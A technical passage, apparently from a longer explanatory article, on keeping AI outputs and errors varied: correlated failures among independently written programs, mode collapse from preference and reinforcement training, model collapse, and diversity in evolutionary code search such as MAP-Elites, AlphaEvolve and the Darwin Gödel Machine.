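The other result comes from an experiment on N-version programming, in which several teams separately write versions of the same program and the versions vote on each output. Calculations of the method's reliability had been based on the assumption that independently written programs would also fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students weren't allowed to discuss the task with one another, and each program had to pass 200 tests.

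Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. Every program was right more than 99 percent of the time, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. The blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) reanalyzes the data and estimates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Some of the students had made the same mistake. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case.

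Knight and Leveson concluded that separate work doesn't guarantee independent failures, and that voting may therefore be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts. They did not conclude that voting is useless.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI. It tried 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with 115 expected if they failed independently. Voting in groups of three still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

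Much of that improvement came from outvoting one bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, single programs would have averaged 173 failures. Voting couldn't remove a mistake that many programs shared. The totals are almost exactly what would result if 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. The most common mistake was calculating the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, which can be much smaller. Programs written by different companies' agents and in all three languages shared failures.

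More testing might have been an easier remedy than voting, since 27 of the 48 programs never failed. A set of 200 random tests misses a fault that affects 419 inputs in a million about 92 percent of the time, while a set of 10,000 misses it only about 1.5 percent of the time. Such tests need a source of correct answers, and Ron and colleagues had a reference program. Developers without one can compare several versions and investigate the inputs on which they differ, so variety is more valuable to them.

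Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit across 224 programming problems and 12 models in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. A vote among five programs raised reliability, the share of problems with every test passed, from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 percent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. That share fell below 30 percent when all the programs came from one model. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt. The calculation assumes that a problem's tests are equally hard, so some of the shortfall may reflect difficult tests. Jo and colleagues make a similar criticism of other null models.

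These experiments show that models don't automatically make independent errors, that voting can help even when errors aren't independent, and that ordinary differences between companies' models already provide some useful variety.

### Getting different errors from one dataset

Models trained on the same data may make the same mistakes. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask when a single dataset can still produce several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same person. Their example is someone who applies to several lenders and needs only one to decide correctly.

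Suppose each of five models has a 10 percent chance of misjudging a particular applicant. If each model learned from its own independent dataset, the probability that all five are wrong would be 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If they learned from the same dataset, that probability would depend on where the errors come from.

The errors may come from gaps in the data. Suppose a group makes up 1 percent of applicants, and lenders can assess its members correctly only with examples from the group. A random dataset of 100 people has a 37 percent chance of including no one from the group, and all five models could then fail on its members, however differently the lenders trained the models. With 500 people, the chance falls to 0.7 percent. Cohen and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the amount of data needed to reduce the probability of joint failure to γ grows in proportion to log(1/γ).

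Errors may also come from the random choices made in training, such as the starting weights. In that case, training again on the same data with new random choices gives each model a fresh chance of being right. This works if the random choices, rather than the particular sample of data, mostly determine the prediction. A learning method is called ρ-pointwise replicable if two datasets drawn from the same population, combined with the same random choices, lead to the same prediction for any given person with probability at least 1 − ρ. If q is the chance that one model misjudges the person, and q is below one half, the probability that all k models do so is at most

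(2q + √ρ)^k

This bound holds for at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of possible datasets. With q = 0.1, ρ = 0.01 and five models, the bound is 0.3⁵, or 0.24 percent, for at least 90 percent of datasets. But replicable methods need a lot of data. If developers have that much, giving each model its own part of the data is usually more efficient.

Systems can also fail together because they share a pretrained model. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a pretrained model has a blind spot that defeats every system built on it. Five systems built on the same model then have at least a 10 percent chance of all failing together. If each system used a different, independently trained model, the chance that all five models had the blind spot would be 1 in 100,000. Repeating only the later training on the shared model generally can't remove the blind spot.

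### When another model is worth its cost

For numerical predictions, the formulas give a simple test. Let A be the mean squared error of the current system and B that of the candidate model, and let r be the average product of their errors divided by √(AB). This version of the correlation includes any bias they share. If the candidate gets a share w of the weight in the average, the combined error is

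(1 − w)²A + w²B + 2w(1 − w)r√(AB)

Giving the candidate a small weight lowers the error whenever

r < √(A/B)

The right-hand side is the current system's typical error divided by the candidate's. Suppose these are 10 and 12, which makes the limit 0.83. If r is 0.6, the best weight for the candidate is 28 percent, and the typical error falls from 10 to 9.6. If r is 0.2, the best weight is 39 percent and the error falls to 8.4. If r is 0.9, the candidate should get no weight. A weaker model can be worth adding, but the weaker it is, the more its errors have to differ from the current system's.

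When models vote, measuring the benefit directly is safer. Engineers can run the system with and without the candidate on questions with known answers, then subtract the new mistakes from the corrected ones. Forecasting researchers use the same approach. *Beyond forecast leaderboards* (2024) values each model by how much the ensemble's accuracy changes without it, and *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) checks how much worse the best team is when it has to be formed without that model. If the second model only flags disagreements for a person to check, engineers should measure how many real errors it exposes and how much time the person spends on false alarms.

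Another model is worth adding if the errors it removes cost more than the model does, and if no other use of the money would remove more. Suppose an insurer's system makes 300 mistakes a month, each costing $50. A second model that prevents 30 of them would save $1,500 and cost $400. But if the same $400 would pay for a better main model that prevents 60, the insurer should buy that first, then measure whether a second model still helps.

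## Keeping a model's outputs varied during training

Asking one model the same question several times is easier than adding a second model, but it helps only if the answers differ. A language model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so its answers vary somewhat. But post-training tends to concentrate the probability on a few typical answers, which researchers call mode collapse (the mode is the most common value in a distribution).

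### Where the variety goes

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the loss of variety in Tulu 3, a family of models whose developers published a version from each stage of training. Each version had 70 billion weights and continued the same poems many times. The variety score is 100 percent minus the average cosine similarity between the continuations.

| Version | Variety |
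|---|---|
| Base model, after pretraining | 45.4% |
| After supervised training on example answers | 20.8% |
| After preference training | 10.8% |

The supervised stage removed more variety than preference training did. Part of that loss is probably harmless, because a base model hasn't learned to follow instructions, so some of its variety is off-task text. Supervised training also doesn't always reduce variety. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), a model's outputs can be less or more varied than the data it should imitate, and fine-tuning can correct both errors. Preference training reduces variety more consistently than supervised training does.

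### Why preference training favours typical answers

Preference training teaches a model to produce answers that people would rate highly. Zhang and colleagues argue that raters favour familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias. They cite findings from psychology that people judge easily processed text to be truer and better. If raters behave this way, the reward for an answer is

reward = true quality + α × log(probability of the answer under the base model)

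where α is the strength of the bias. The researchers estimated α from 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had scored as equally correct. Answers with a higher probability under a base model tended to get higher ratings for helpfulness, and α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Some of this may not be bias, since equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and the more predictable one may really be more helpful.

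Training usually includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the base model. The ideal result of this training gives each answer a probability proportional to

(base probability)^γ × exp(true quality / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which favours answers that were already common. Suppose a base model tells three equally good jokes about coffee 50, 30 and 20 percent of the time. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, γ is 4, and the shares become 87, 11 and 2 percent. These numbers only illustrate the mechanism, because the study estimated α from the average probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. A more accurate model of the raters' preferences wouldn't solve the problem, because it would reproduce their bias.

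The same mechanism could make different companies' models more alike. If two models start out telling the same three jokes 50, 30 and 20 percent of the time, they choose the same joke 38 percent of the time before preference training and 76 percent after it. This may contribute to the repetition across models that Jiang and colleagues reported, although Schaeffer and colleagues dispute the strength of the evidence for that repetition.

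### Why reinforcement learning favours methods that already work

In mathematics and programming, software can often check whether an answer is right. Developers use these checks for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts each problem several times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Suppose two methods solve a problem equally well, but the model uses one nine times as often. Training then rewards that method about nine times as often, and the model may gradually stop using the other.

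Researchers track this narrowing with policy entropy. A policy is the set of probabilities from which a model chooses its next token, and its entropy is

H = −average of log(probability of the chosen token)

taken over many tokens that the model generates. If the model always chose among four equally likely tokens, H would be 1.39, using natural logarithms. If one of the four had a probability of 97 percent and the others 1 percent each, H would be 0.17.

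Low entropy alone doesn't show that a model can solve fewer problems. Researchers test whether it can with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The table compares a broad policy, which has a 0.3 chance of solving any given problem on each attempt, with a narrow policy, which has a 0.9 chance on half the problems and no chance on the rest.

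| Attempts (k) | Broad policy | Narrow policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 45% |
| 2 | 51% | 49.5% |
| 5 | 83% | 50% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 50% |

The narrow policy is better for a user who reads only one answer. With two attempts, the broad policy is already slightly better, provided that a person or program can recognise the right answer.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Trained models did better than their base models on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts (k) grew, in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In another experiment, training raised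 pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5 percent but lowered pass@256.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. The researchers checked 25 very hard problems that a base model had answered correctly and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them. They concluded that this kind of training makes a model quicker to find solutions already within its reach, but doesn't add new ones.

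Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, proposed a formula for the exchange:

R = −a × exp(H) + b

R is accuracy on test problems, and a and b are constants that depend on the model and the training data. The term exp(H) is the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same entropy. If a is 10 and b is 50, reducing exp(H) from 2 to 1 raises accuracy from 30 to 40 percent. Entropy is then zero and can't fall further, so 40 percent is the maximum. In runs with 11 models, 73 percent of the entropy loss and 76 percent of the gain in accuracy occurred in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps.

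### Whether accuracy has to cost variety

The formula describes training without control on entropy, but accuracy can rise without a loss of entropy. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) added a reward for entropy that applied only when entropy fell below its level before training. Accuracy on a mathematics competition kept rising and passed that of an ordinary run, whose entropy had collapsed. Higher entropy isn't always better, however. In the same study, models with higher entropy tended to be less accurate at programming, and *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that several studies improved performance by reducing entropy.

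Researchers have also objected to the claim that reinforcement learning adds nothing new. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out that developers often give a model only eight attempts per problem during training. One success in eight suggests that the model has about a 1/8 chance of solving the problem on each attempt, which makes pass@256 practically 100 percent. More training on that problem can hardly improve pass@256, but it still narrows the range of the model's outputs. On two hard benchmarks, going from 5 to 20 passes through the training data raised pass@1 from 37.3 to 37.7 percent and lowered pass@256 from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

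Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but more problems stopped being solvable. A fall in the total number of solvable problems therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned nothing new. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks.

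Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, looked for the point at which solutions disappear. They used a number puzzle for which a program can list every solution. For example, 4, 5, 7 and 9 can make 24 as 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 or as 4 × 9 − 7 − 5. In one training run, the share of all valid solutions that the model found in 320 attempts per puzzle rose from 10 to 34 percent by step 50, partly because the model learned to format answers correctly. The share then fell to 11 percent by step 275. As that share fell, pass@1 rose from 5 to 29 percent.

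The fully trained model mainly lost variety in the solutions it started, and it could still complete many of those it had stopped finding. For rarely used openings, it reached a valid solution with that opening 2 percent of the time by itself and 21 percent of the time when Zhou and Li supplied the first number and operation.

Longer training can extend the range of problems a model solves, though not indefinitely. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reported that prolonged reinforcement learning found strategies that the base model missed even with extensive sampling. But NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that after thousands of steps the gains shrank and performance sometimes got worse. The company's researchers then had the model make more attempts per problem.

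*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) has evidence for both sides. After an apparent plateau, 2,000 more steps raised accuracy from 30.0 to 40.8 percent. But a separate test covered 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after reinforcement learning, and the base model solved all of them within 64 attempts each.

A common training method compares the reward for each attempt with the average for that problem, so if every attempt fails, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) therefore trained each model on a few problems near the limit of what it could solve, using solutions written by a stronger model, and then applied reinforcement learning. Across five models, pass@256 averaged 9.8 points above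 the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Much of the gain may have come from the stronger model, since Yue and colleagues had already found that training on a stronger model's reasoning extends what a model can solve.

Common training recipes tend to make a model's outputs more reliable but less varied, though this loss of variety isn't inherent to reinforcement learning. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) suggests that training mostly sharpens what a model can already do, but may produce new behaviour on problems near the limit of its ability.

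### Choosing a remedy

Developers can protect variety during training or recover some of it afterwards.

| Remedy | Mechanism | Measured effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy or divergence penalty on all tokens | Discourages low entropy, or distance from the starting model | Stabilised entropy without raising accuracy (Cui and colleagues) | Sensitive to its strength; a divergence penalty lowered pass@128 (Yue and colleagues) |
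| Penalty on selected tokens (KL-Cov) | Restrains the few tokens that cause most of the entropy loss | Average mathematics accuracy rose from 38.6 to 40.6% in a 7-billion-weight model and from 45.8 to 52.2% in a 32-billion-weight one (Cui and colleagues) | More settings to tune, and nobody knows the best level of entropy |
| Reward for distinct correct answers | Gives unusual good answers a larger reward | Higher pass@1 and pass@k in competition mathematics | Needs a reliable test of whether two answers really differ |
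| Blending in an earlier version's weights | Brings back openings that training had suppressed | 37% more of the valid solutions found, with no loss of pass@1 (Zhou and Li) | Developers must keep earlier versions; the measured gain is for a simple puzzle |
| Asking for several answers with probabilities | Makes a varied list the typical reply | 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety in creative writing (Zhang and colleagues) | Longer outputs, and lower quality in some smaller models |
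| Higher temperature | Makes unlikely tokens more likely | Slightly higher pass@k, still below the base model (Yue and colleagues) | More errors per attempt |

KL-Cov works because some tokens affect entropy more than others during training. Entropy falls when training makes an already likely token more likely, and rises when it does the same for a rare one. Cui and colleagues scored each token by how strongly a high probability coincided with a high reward. The top 0.02 percent of tokens scored 5.65 on average, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. KL-Cov penalises changes only to the highest-scoring 0.2 percent of tokens in the smaller model and 0.02 percent in the larger one.

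Rewarding distinct answers changes the training objective. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality*, a 2025 paper by Tianjian Li and colleagues, combines a reward for quality with a measure of how much an answer differs in meaning from the model's other attempts. If five of six correct attempts use the same method, the sixth gets the largest reward. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes similar methods for open-ended tasks, including DivPO, which selects good but rare answers for training, and CRPO, which rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness.

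Users can apply the prompting method without retraining the model. For example, they ask for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. In the test with poems, this preserved about 67 percent of the base model's variety after preference training, compared with 24 percent for an ordinary request. Much of the variety that seems lost is therefore still in the model.

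The stated probabilities may matter less than the request for several answers. People rated the variety of jokes on a scale from 1 to 4, and the average was 1.83 when the model was asked for one joke at a time, 2.93 for a plain list and 3.01 for a list with probabilities. The probabilities helped more with poems, where the averages were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that on simple questions with many valid answers, asking for probabilities did about as well as just asking for all the answers, and sometimes worse.

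Raising the temperature T replaces each probability p with p^(1/T) and rescales the results to sum to 1. If a model could do this to whole answers, a temperature of 4 would exactly undo the γ of 4 in the joke example and restore the shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent. But it would also weaken the model's preference for quality. A bad joke that had been 10,000 times less likely than a good one would be only 10 times less likely. In practice, temperature applies to each token separately, so one badly chosen token can spoil a long solution. Raising the temperature may also add little variety, since most of the similarity that Jiang and colleagues measured remained at a temperature of 2.0 with improbable tokens filtered out.

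### Training on the output of earlier models

Variety can also disappear from one model to the next. In a 2023 preprint and then in *Nature* in July 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described an effect they called model collapse: when each model is trained on text generated by the one before it, rare content disappears first and the output eventually degrades. If a fact appears in one of every 1,000 documents, and a model generates 1,000 documents to train its successor, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them contains the fact. In that case, a successor trained only on those documents can't recover it.

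In April 2024, between the preprint and the *Nature* article, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued that the problem comes from discarding the real data, and that developers can avoid it by adding generated data to what they already have. Suppose each model estimates an average height from 1,000 measurements and generates 1,000 new ones for the next model. If the new measurements replace the old, every generation adds an equally large random error, so the variance of the error after n generations is n times what it was after the first. If the measurements accumulate, the newest batch is only 1/n of the total, and its error adds only 1/n² as much variance. The total is then

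1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times the original variance, which never exceeds 1.65. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a similar limit for linear regression and saw the same contrast in experiments with language models and other generative models. Shumailov and colleagues had also found much less damage when they kept 10 percent of the original data.

By 2026, models were also being deliberately trained on model output, and the effect depends on how varied that output is and where it comes from. Zhang and colleagues had two models each write 1,000 mathematics questions and another model write solutions, then trained three smaller models on the questions and solutions. Before training, the smaller models averaged 32.8 percent on three benchmarks. Accuracy fell to 30.6 percent when the questions came from ordinary requests, and rose to 37.5 percent when they came from the prompting method with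 the most varied output. Cai and colleagues also improved models by training them on solutions written by a stronger model.

These experiments cover only one step or a few rounds of training, so they don't test what happens over many generations. Keeping real data is also hard if developers gather new text from the web and can't tell which of it people wrote.

### Which uses need varied outputs

Variety matters most while a model is learning to solve new problems by trial and error. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, eight attempts produce at least one success 7.7 percent of the time. A model that only repeats one failing method never gets a reward. The table applies the three conditions for necessity to this and other uses of variety.

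| Use | Does variety shrink by default? | Does the loss break a needed function? | Is there an easier remedy? | Deliberate variety is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning new solutions by reinforcement | Usually | Yes, because training gets no successes to reinforce | Sometimes, if a stronger model can supply solutions | Necessary where no such solutions exist |
| Making many attempts and checking each one | Often | Yes, for problems that only rare methods solve | Often: stop training earlier, or blend in an earlier version | Helpful |
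| Giving one right answer | Often | No | Not needed | Unnecessary, and harmful if it lowers accuracy |
| Suggesting ideas | Usually | Yes, if the user needs a range | Yes: ask for several answers | Helpful |
| Training successive models on generated data | Yes, if developers discard the real data | Yes, because rare content disappears | Yes: keep the real data | Helpful |

A developer may need both a broad and a narrow model. For example, a company could keep entropy high while its model learns to write programs, then narrow the version it sells, because customers see only one program per request. It could keep the broader version as the starting point for later training.

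Narrowing a model's outputs too much can cause problems even when it gives only one answer, if users rely on its confidence. Jin and colleagues found that training made their model more confident in both right and wrong answers and reduced the gap in confidence between them. A company that sends only low-confidence answers to a human reviewer would then miss more errors. To avoid this, the model's probabilities have to reflect how often it is right, but its answers don't have to vary.

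## Keeping candidates varied in evolutionary and open-ended search

Variety can also disappear during a search, even if the model that proposes new candidates never changes. An evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates, such as robot controllers or computer programs. It gives each candidate a fitness score, makes altered copies of some (mutation), and repeats. If only the highest scorers survive, the population soon consists of near-copies of one early success, a problem researchers call premature convergence.

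Premature convergence does harm when the route to the best solution passes through candidates that score badly, known as stepping stones, but not when small improvements lead all the way there. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a Chinese finger trap. The wearer has to push their fingers together before they can get free, even though pulling them apart looks like progress.

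### A maze that misleads the search

Lehman and Stanley tested the problem with simulated robots in mazes. A small neural network steered each robot, using sensors for nearby walls and the direction of the goal. The ordinary search gave higher scores to robots that finished closer to the goal, measured in a straight line. In the hard maze, some dead ends are close to the goal, so the search has to pass through lower-scoring robots before it finds one that reaches the goal.

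Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal. It rewards a robot for finishing where no earlier robot has finished:

novelty = average squared distance to the k nearest final positions of other robots

The other robots are the rest of the current population and an archive of earlier robots that were unusual when they appeared. With k = 2, a robot that stops 3 and 5 units from its two nearest neighbours scores (9 + 25) / 2 = 17, and a robot that stops 1 unit from each of its own scores 1.

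| Maze | Runs solved by rewarding closeness | Runs solved by rewarding novelty | Runs solved by random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | – |

In the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal was no better than choosing parents at random. In the medium maze, it always succeeded eventually but took about three times as many trials as novelty search.

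Novelty search failed in the open maze because a robot could leave the maze and reach an unlimited number of new positions, each counted as novel, without learning to avoid walls. The number of measurements does not explain the failure, since novelty search still solved the enclosed hard maze without a significant slowdown when Lehman and Stanley described each robot by 200 positions along its route instead of one. Its success in one maze and failure in the other fit the "no free lunch" theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready, which state that no search method is better than another when averaged over all possible problems. Novelty search did well in the enclosed maze because its measure of difference suited the problem, comparing robots by position when the goal was also a position.

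The robots would also have solved the hard maze with a better score. If the designers had scored them by the remaining length of the route, robots in dead ends would no longer have earned high scores. But the designers would have needed to know the route, and for ambitious problems nobody knows the intermediate steps in advance.

### Keeping the best of each kind

Novelty search discards information about quality. Quality-diversity methods use both, and the best known is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). It works as follows:

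1. Choose a few features that describe how candidates differ, and divide their ranges into cells.
2. Score some initial candidates and put each in the cell that matches its features.
3. Pick an occupied cell at random and mutate the candidate in it.
4. Measure the new candidate's features and score.
5. Keep it if its cell is empty or if it scores higher than the current occupant. Otherwise discard it.
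6. Return to step 3.

Suppose the candidates are programs that plan delivery routes. The features are length (short or long) and running time (fast or slow), which makes four cells. The search starts with program A, which is short and fast and scores 60.

| Step | Parent | New program | Cell | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | Long, slow | 40 | Fills an empty cell |
| 2 | A | C | Short, fast | 65 | Replaces A |
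| 3 | C | D | Long, slow | 35 | Discarded, because B scores 40 |
| 4 | B | E | Long, fast | 80 | Fills an empty cell |

A greedy search keeps only the best program so far, so it would have discarded B at step 1 and could not have reached E through B. MAP-Elites kept B because it was the best long, slow program, even though it was worse than A.

This protection requires many evaluations, as Mouret (2018) notes of MAP-Elites in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*. Two features with ten divisions each make 100 cells. If all of them are occupied, the best candidate is the parent of only one mutation in 100, and a third feature with ten divisions would raise the number of cells to 1,000. Mouret also argues that the winners in different cells probably share much of their underlying design, as successful species do. Candidates can therefore behave very differently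 even when their designs are similar.

### Separate populations with occasional exchange

Another way to stop one successful candidate from taking over is to divide the population into islands that evolve separately and sometimes exchange their best members. In *RankEvolve* (2026), a system that searches for document-retrieval algorithms, each island has its own MAP-Elites grid. At regular intervals, a share of each island's best programs moves to the neighbouring islands. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) arranges its islands in a ring and gives each one access to the best programs of its two neighbours. A language-model agent decides whether to use them.

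Islands can reduce the risk that the whole search gets stuck, but each gets a smaller budget. Suppose one large population gets stuck 60 percent of the time. If four islands each had the same risk independently, all four would get stuck only 13 percent of the time (0.6⁴). But if having only a quarter of the budget raised each island's risk to 90 percent, all four would get stuck 66 percent of the time (0.9⁴), and the single population would be the better choice.

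The timing of exchanges between islands also matters. *Adaptive Graph-of-Islands Evolution for Automatic Feature Engineering with LLMs* (2026) describes a system that creates new input variables for prediction models. In that system, exchanging on a fixed schedule wasted effort while an island was still improving, and exchanging at random was worse because it brought in unrelated material.

### AlphaEvolve and the source of its success

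In recent systems, a language model makes the mutations. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that gives earlier programs and their scores to Gemini models, which propose improvements. A separate program tests every proposal. The database of earlier programs combines ideas from MAP-Elites and islands. On more than 50 mathematical problems, the system matched the best known construction in about 75 percent of cases and improved on it in about 20 percent. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous method.

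Novikov and colleagues noticed that optimising several scores at once often gave a better result on the one score they cared about. They suggest that programs scoring well on different measures have different structures, so showing the model these programs leads to more varied proposals.

Language models may need help keeping candidates varied. According to *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), researchers keep observing that mutations by language models push programs towards particular structures. This would reduce variety even without strict selection.

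AlphaEvolve's results can't show that its varied database was responsible for them, because the system has many other parts. For example, it evolves its own prompts, and Graphcore Research's *AlphaEvolve* reports that progress was slower without this. Researchers can test one part with an ablation, which removes that part and measures how much worse the system performs.

### What is lost without the archive

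The clearest ablation of variety comes from *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The system starts with a simple coding agent built on a fixed language model and has it rewrite its own code, for instance to add better editing tools. It tests each new version on programming tasks and stores every version that can still edit code. High scorers and versions with few offspring are more likely to become parents, but nearly every stored version has some chance.

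The table compares the full system with two ablations after 80 new versions. SWE-bench and Polyglot are collections of programming tasks.

| Which version becomes the parent | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| (Starting agent) | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Any stored version, favouring good and little-used ones | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always the best version so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

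The ablation in the last row always continues from the latest version, so it removes both variety and the ability to undo a bad change. The 27 points it loses on SWE-bench therefore can't all be attributed to lost variety. A greedy search, which continues from the best version instead, recovers 16.7 of those points and nearly doubles the starting score. Only the other 10.3 points come from branching off versions that were not the best. In this system, variety was very helpful but not necessary for progress.

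The Polyglot scores come from only 50 tasks, so the 8-point difference between the full and the greedy system is four tasks. Three runs of the full system averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3, so luck in the full system's run is unlikely to explain the difference.

The best SWE-bench agent descended from two versions that each scored lower than their parents, which is more direct evidence of stepping stones. A successor system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, uses this idea to choose parents. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it guides the search by a measure of how productive all of an agent's descendants are as a group.

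Another successor can rewrite the procedure it uses to improve itself. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, ran it five times on two tasks: predicting whether a conference accepted a paper, and designing rewards to train a simulated robot. Without the archive, the typical test score fell from 0.710 to 0.0 on papers and from 0.372 to 0.116 on robots. Zhang and colleagues conclude that open-ended exploration is necessary for sustained improvement. But in this ablation each new agent replaced the previous one even if it was worse, so the ablation removed both variety and the ability to return to earlier agents. The results without the archive also varied widely, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0 to 0.560 for papers. The starting agent had scored zero on the paper task only because its answers were in the wrong format.

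Ablations of other systems show smaller or less certain benefits:

- In the system for inventing input variables, merging the islands into one pool caused the largest loss of any change tested.
- *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that MAP-Elites and the pattern of exchange between islands were important for beating AlphaEvolve's results. On one problem, packing 26 circles into a square, a simple baseline did match the full system but needed more than twice as many evaluations. Variety saved effort there without being required.
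- *LEVI* (2026) compared three archives of programs for scheduling computing jobs. The most varied archive was full of poor programs. The least varied one reached a best score of 49.3, and the full method, which was in between, reached 50.4.

### When greedy search is enough

Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, ran the largest test of whether these mechanisms help in general. They compared 30 search methods on three mathematical problems with four language models, using more than 3.1 million generated programs. They started with greedy search and added, one at a time, the parts of OpenEvolve, an open-source system like AlphaEvolve.

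Larger archives of top scorers gave no significant gain for any of the 12 combinations of model and problem. This is weak evidence against variety, since the top scorers may be near-copies of each other. The stronger evidence is that the full OpenEvolve method, with its grid and islands, beat greedy search on a majority of the 12 combinations in only 3 percent of resampled comparisons, the lowest figure of any method. The best method picked a random earlier program 20 percent of the time and the top-scoring one otherwise. It beat greedy search on a majority of the combinations in 91 percent of comparisons, but this was no longer statistically significant after Gupta and colleagues corrected for the number of methods they had tried.

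Greedy search had some variety in this test too, because each method got five independent runs and only the best result counted. Five separate runs are similar to five islands that never exchange anything. Variety among the methods also helped when the researchers narrowed the runs in stages. They started 12 runs with different methods and cut them to five, two and one at the quarter, half and three-quarter marks, which takes as much compute as five full runs. This averaged 85.75 percent, compared with 84.35 percent for five greedy runs.

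*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) went further with greedy search. In its method, a language model writes up to 512 edits of the best program so far. The best edit replaces that program if it is at least as good, and the process repeats. The models used had 20 to 32 billion weights.

| Problem | Keeping only the best program | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles (higher is better) | 2.635983 | 2.635863 |
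| Erdős's minimum-overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380898 | 0.380923 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher is better) | 1.1095 | 1.1584 |

On the Erdős problem, Beck and colleagues also tried adding sub-populations, several top programs, or programs chosen for being different. None of these helped significantly, and most made the results worse. On the problem about sets, other simple methods did as badly as the greedy one, and the starting program was misleading because it searched only small numbers. With a different model, a hint about the known solution and no starting program, greedy search reached 99 percent of AlphaEvolve's score. Missing knowledge of the problem seems to have limited the search there more than a lack of variety in the archive did.

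These searches still depend on varied proposals. If the model had written the same edit 512 times, it would have made no more progress than by writing it once. A frozen model's ordinary randomness supplied enough variety that the search could keep only the current best candidate.

A strong model may not even need that much structure. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared two simple methods with ShinkaEvolve, another elaborate evolutionary system, on nine mathematical problems with $20 for each attempt. Repeatedly asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a program from scratch matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine. Showing the model a random selection of working programs from the previous round did so on six. The second method isn't greedy, however, because it selects programs without using their scores. ShinkaEvolve also spent part of its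 budget on weaker models and had only one run per problem.

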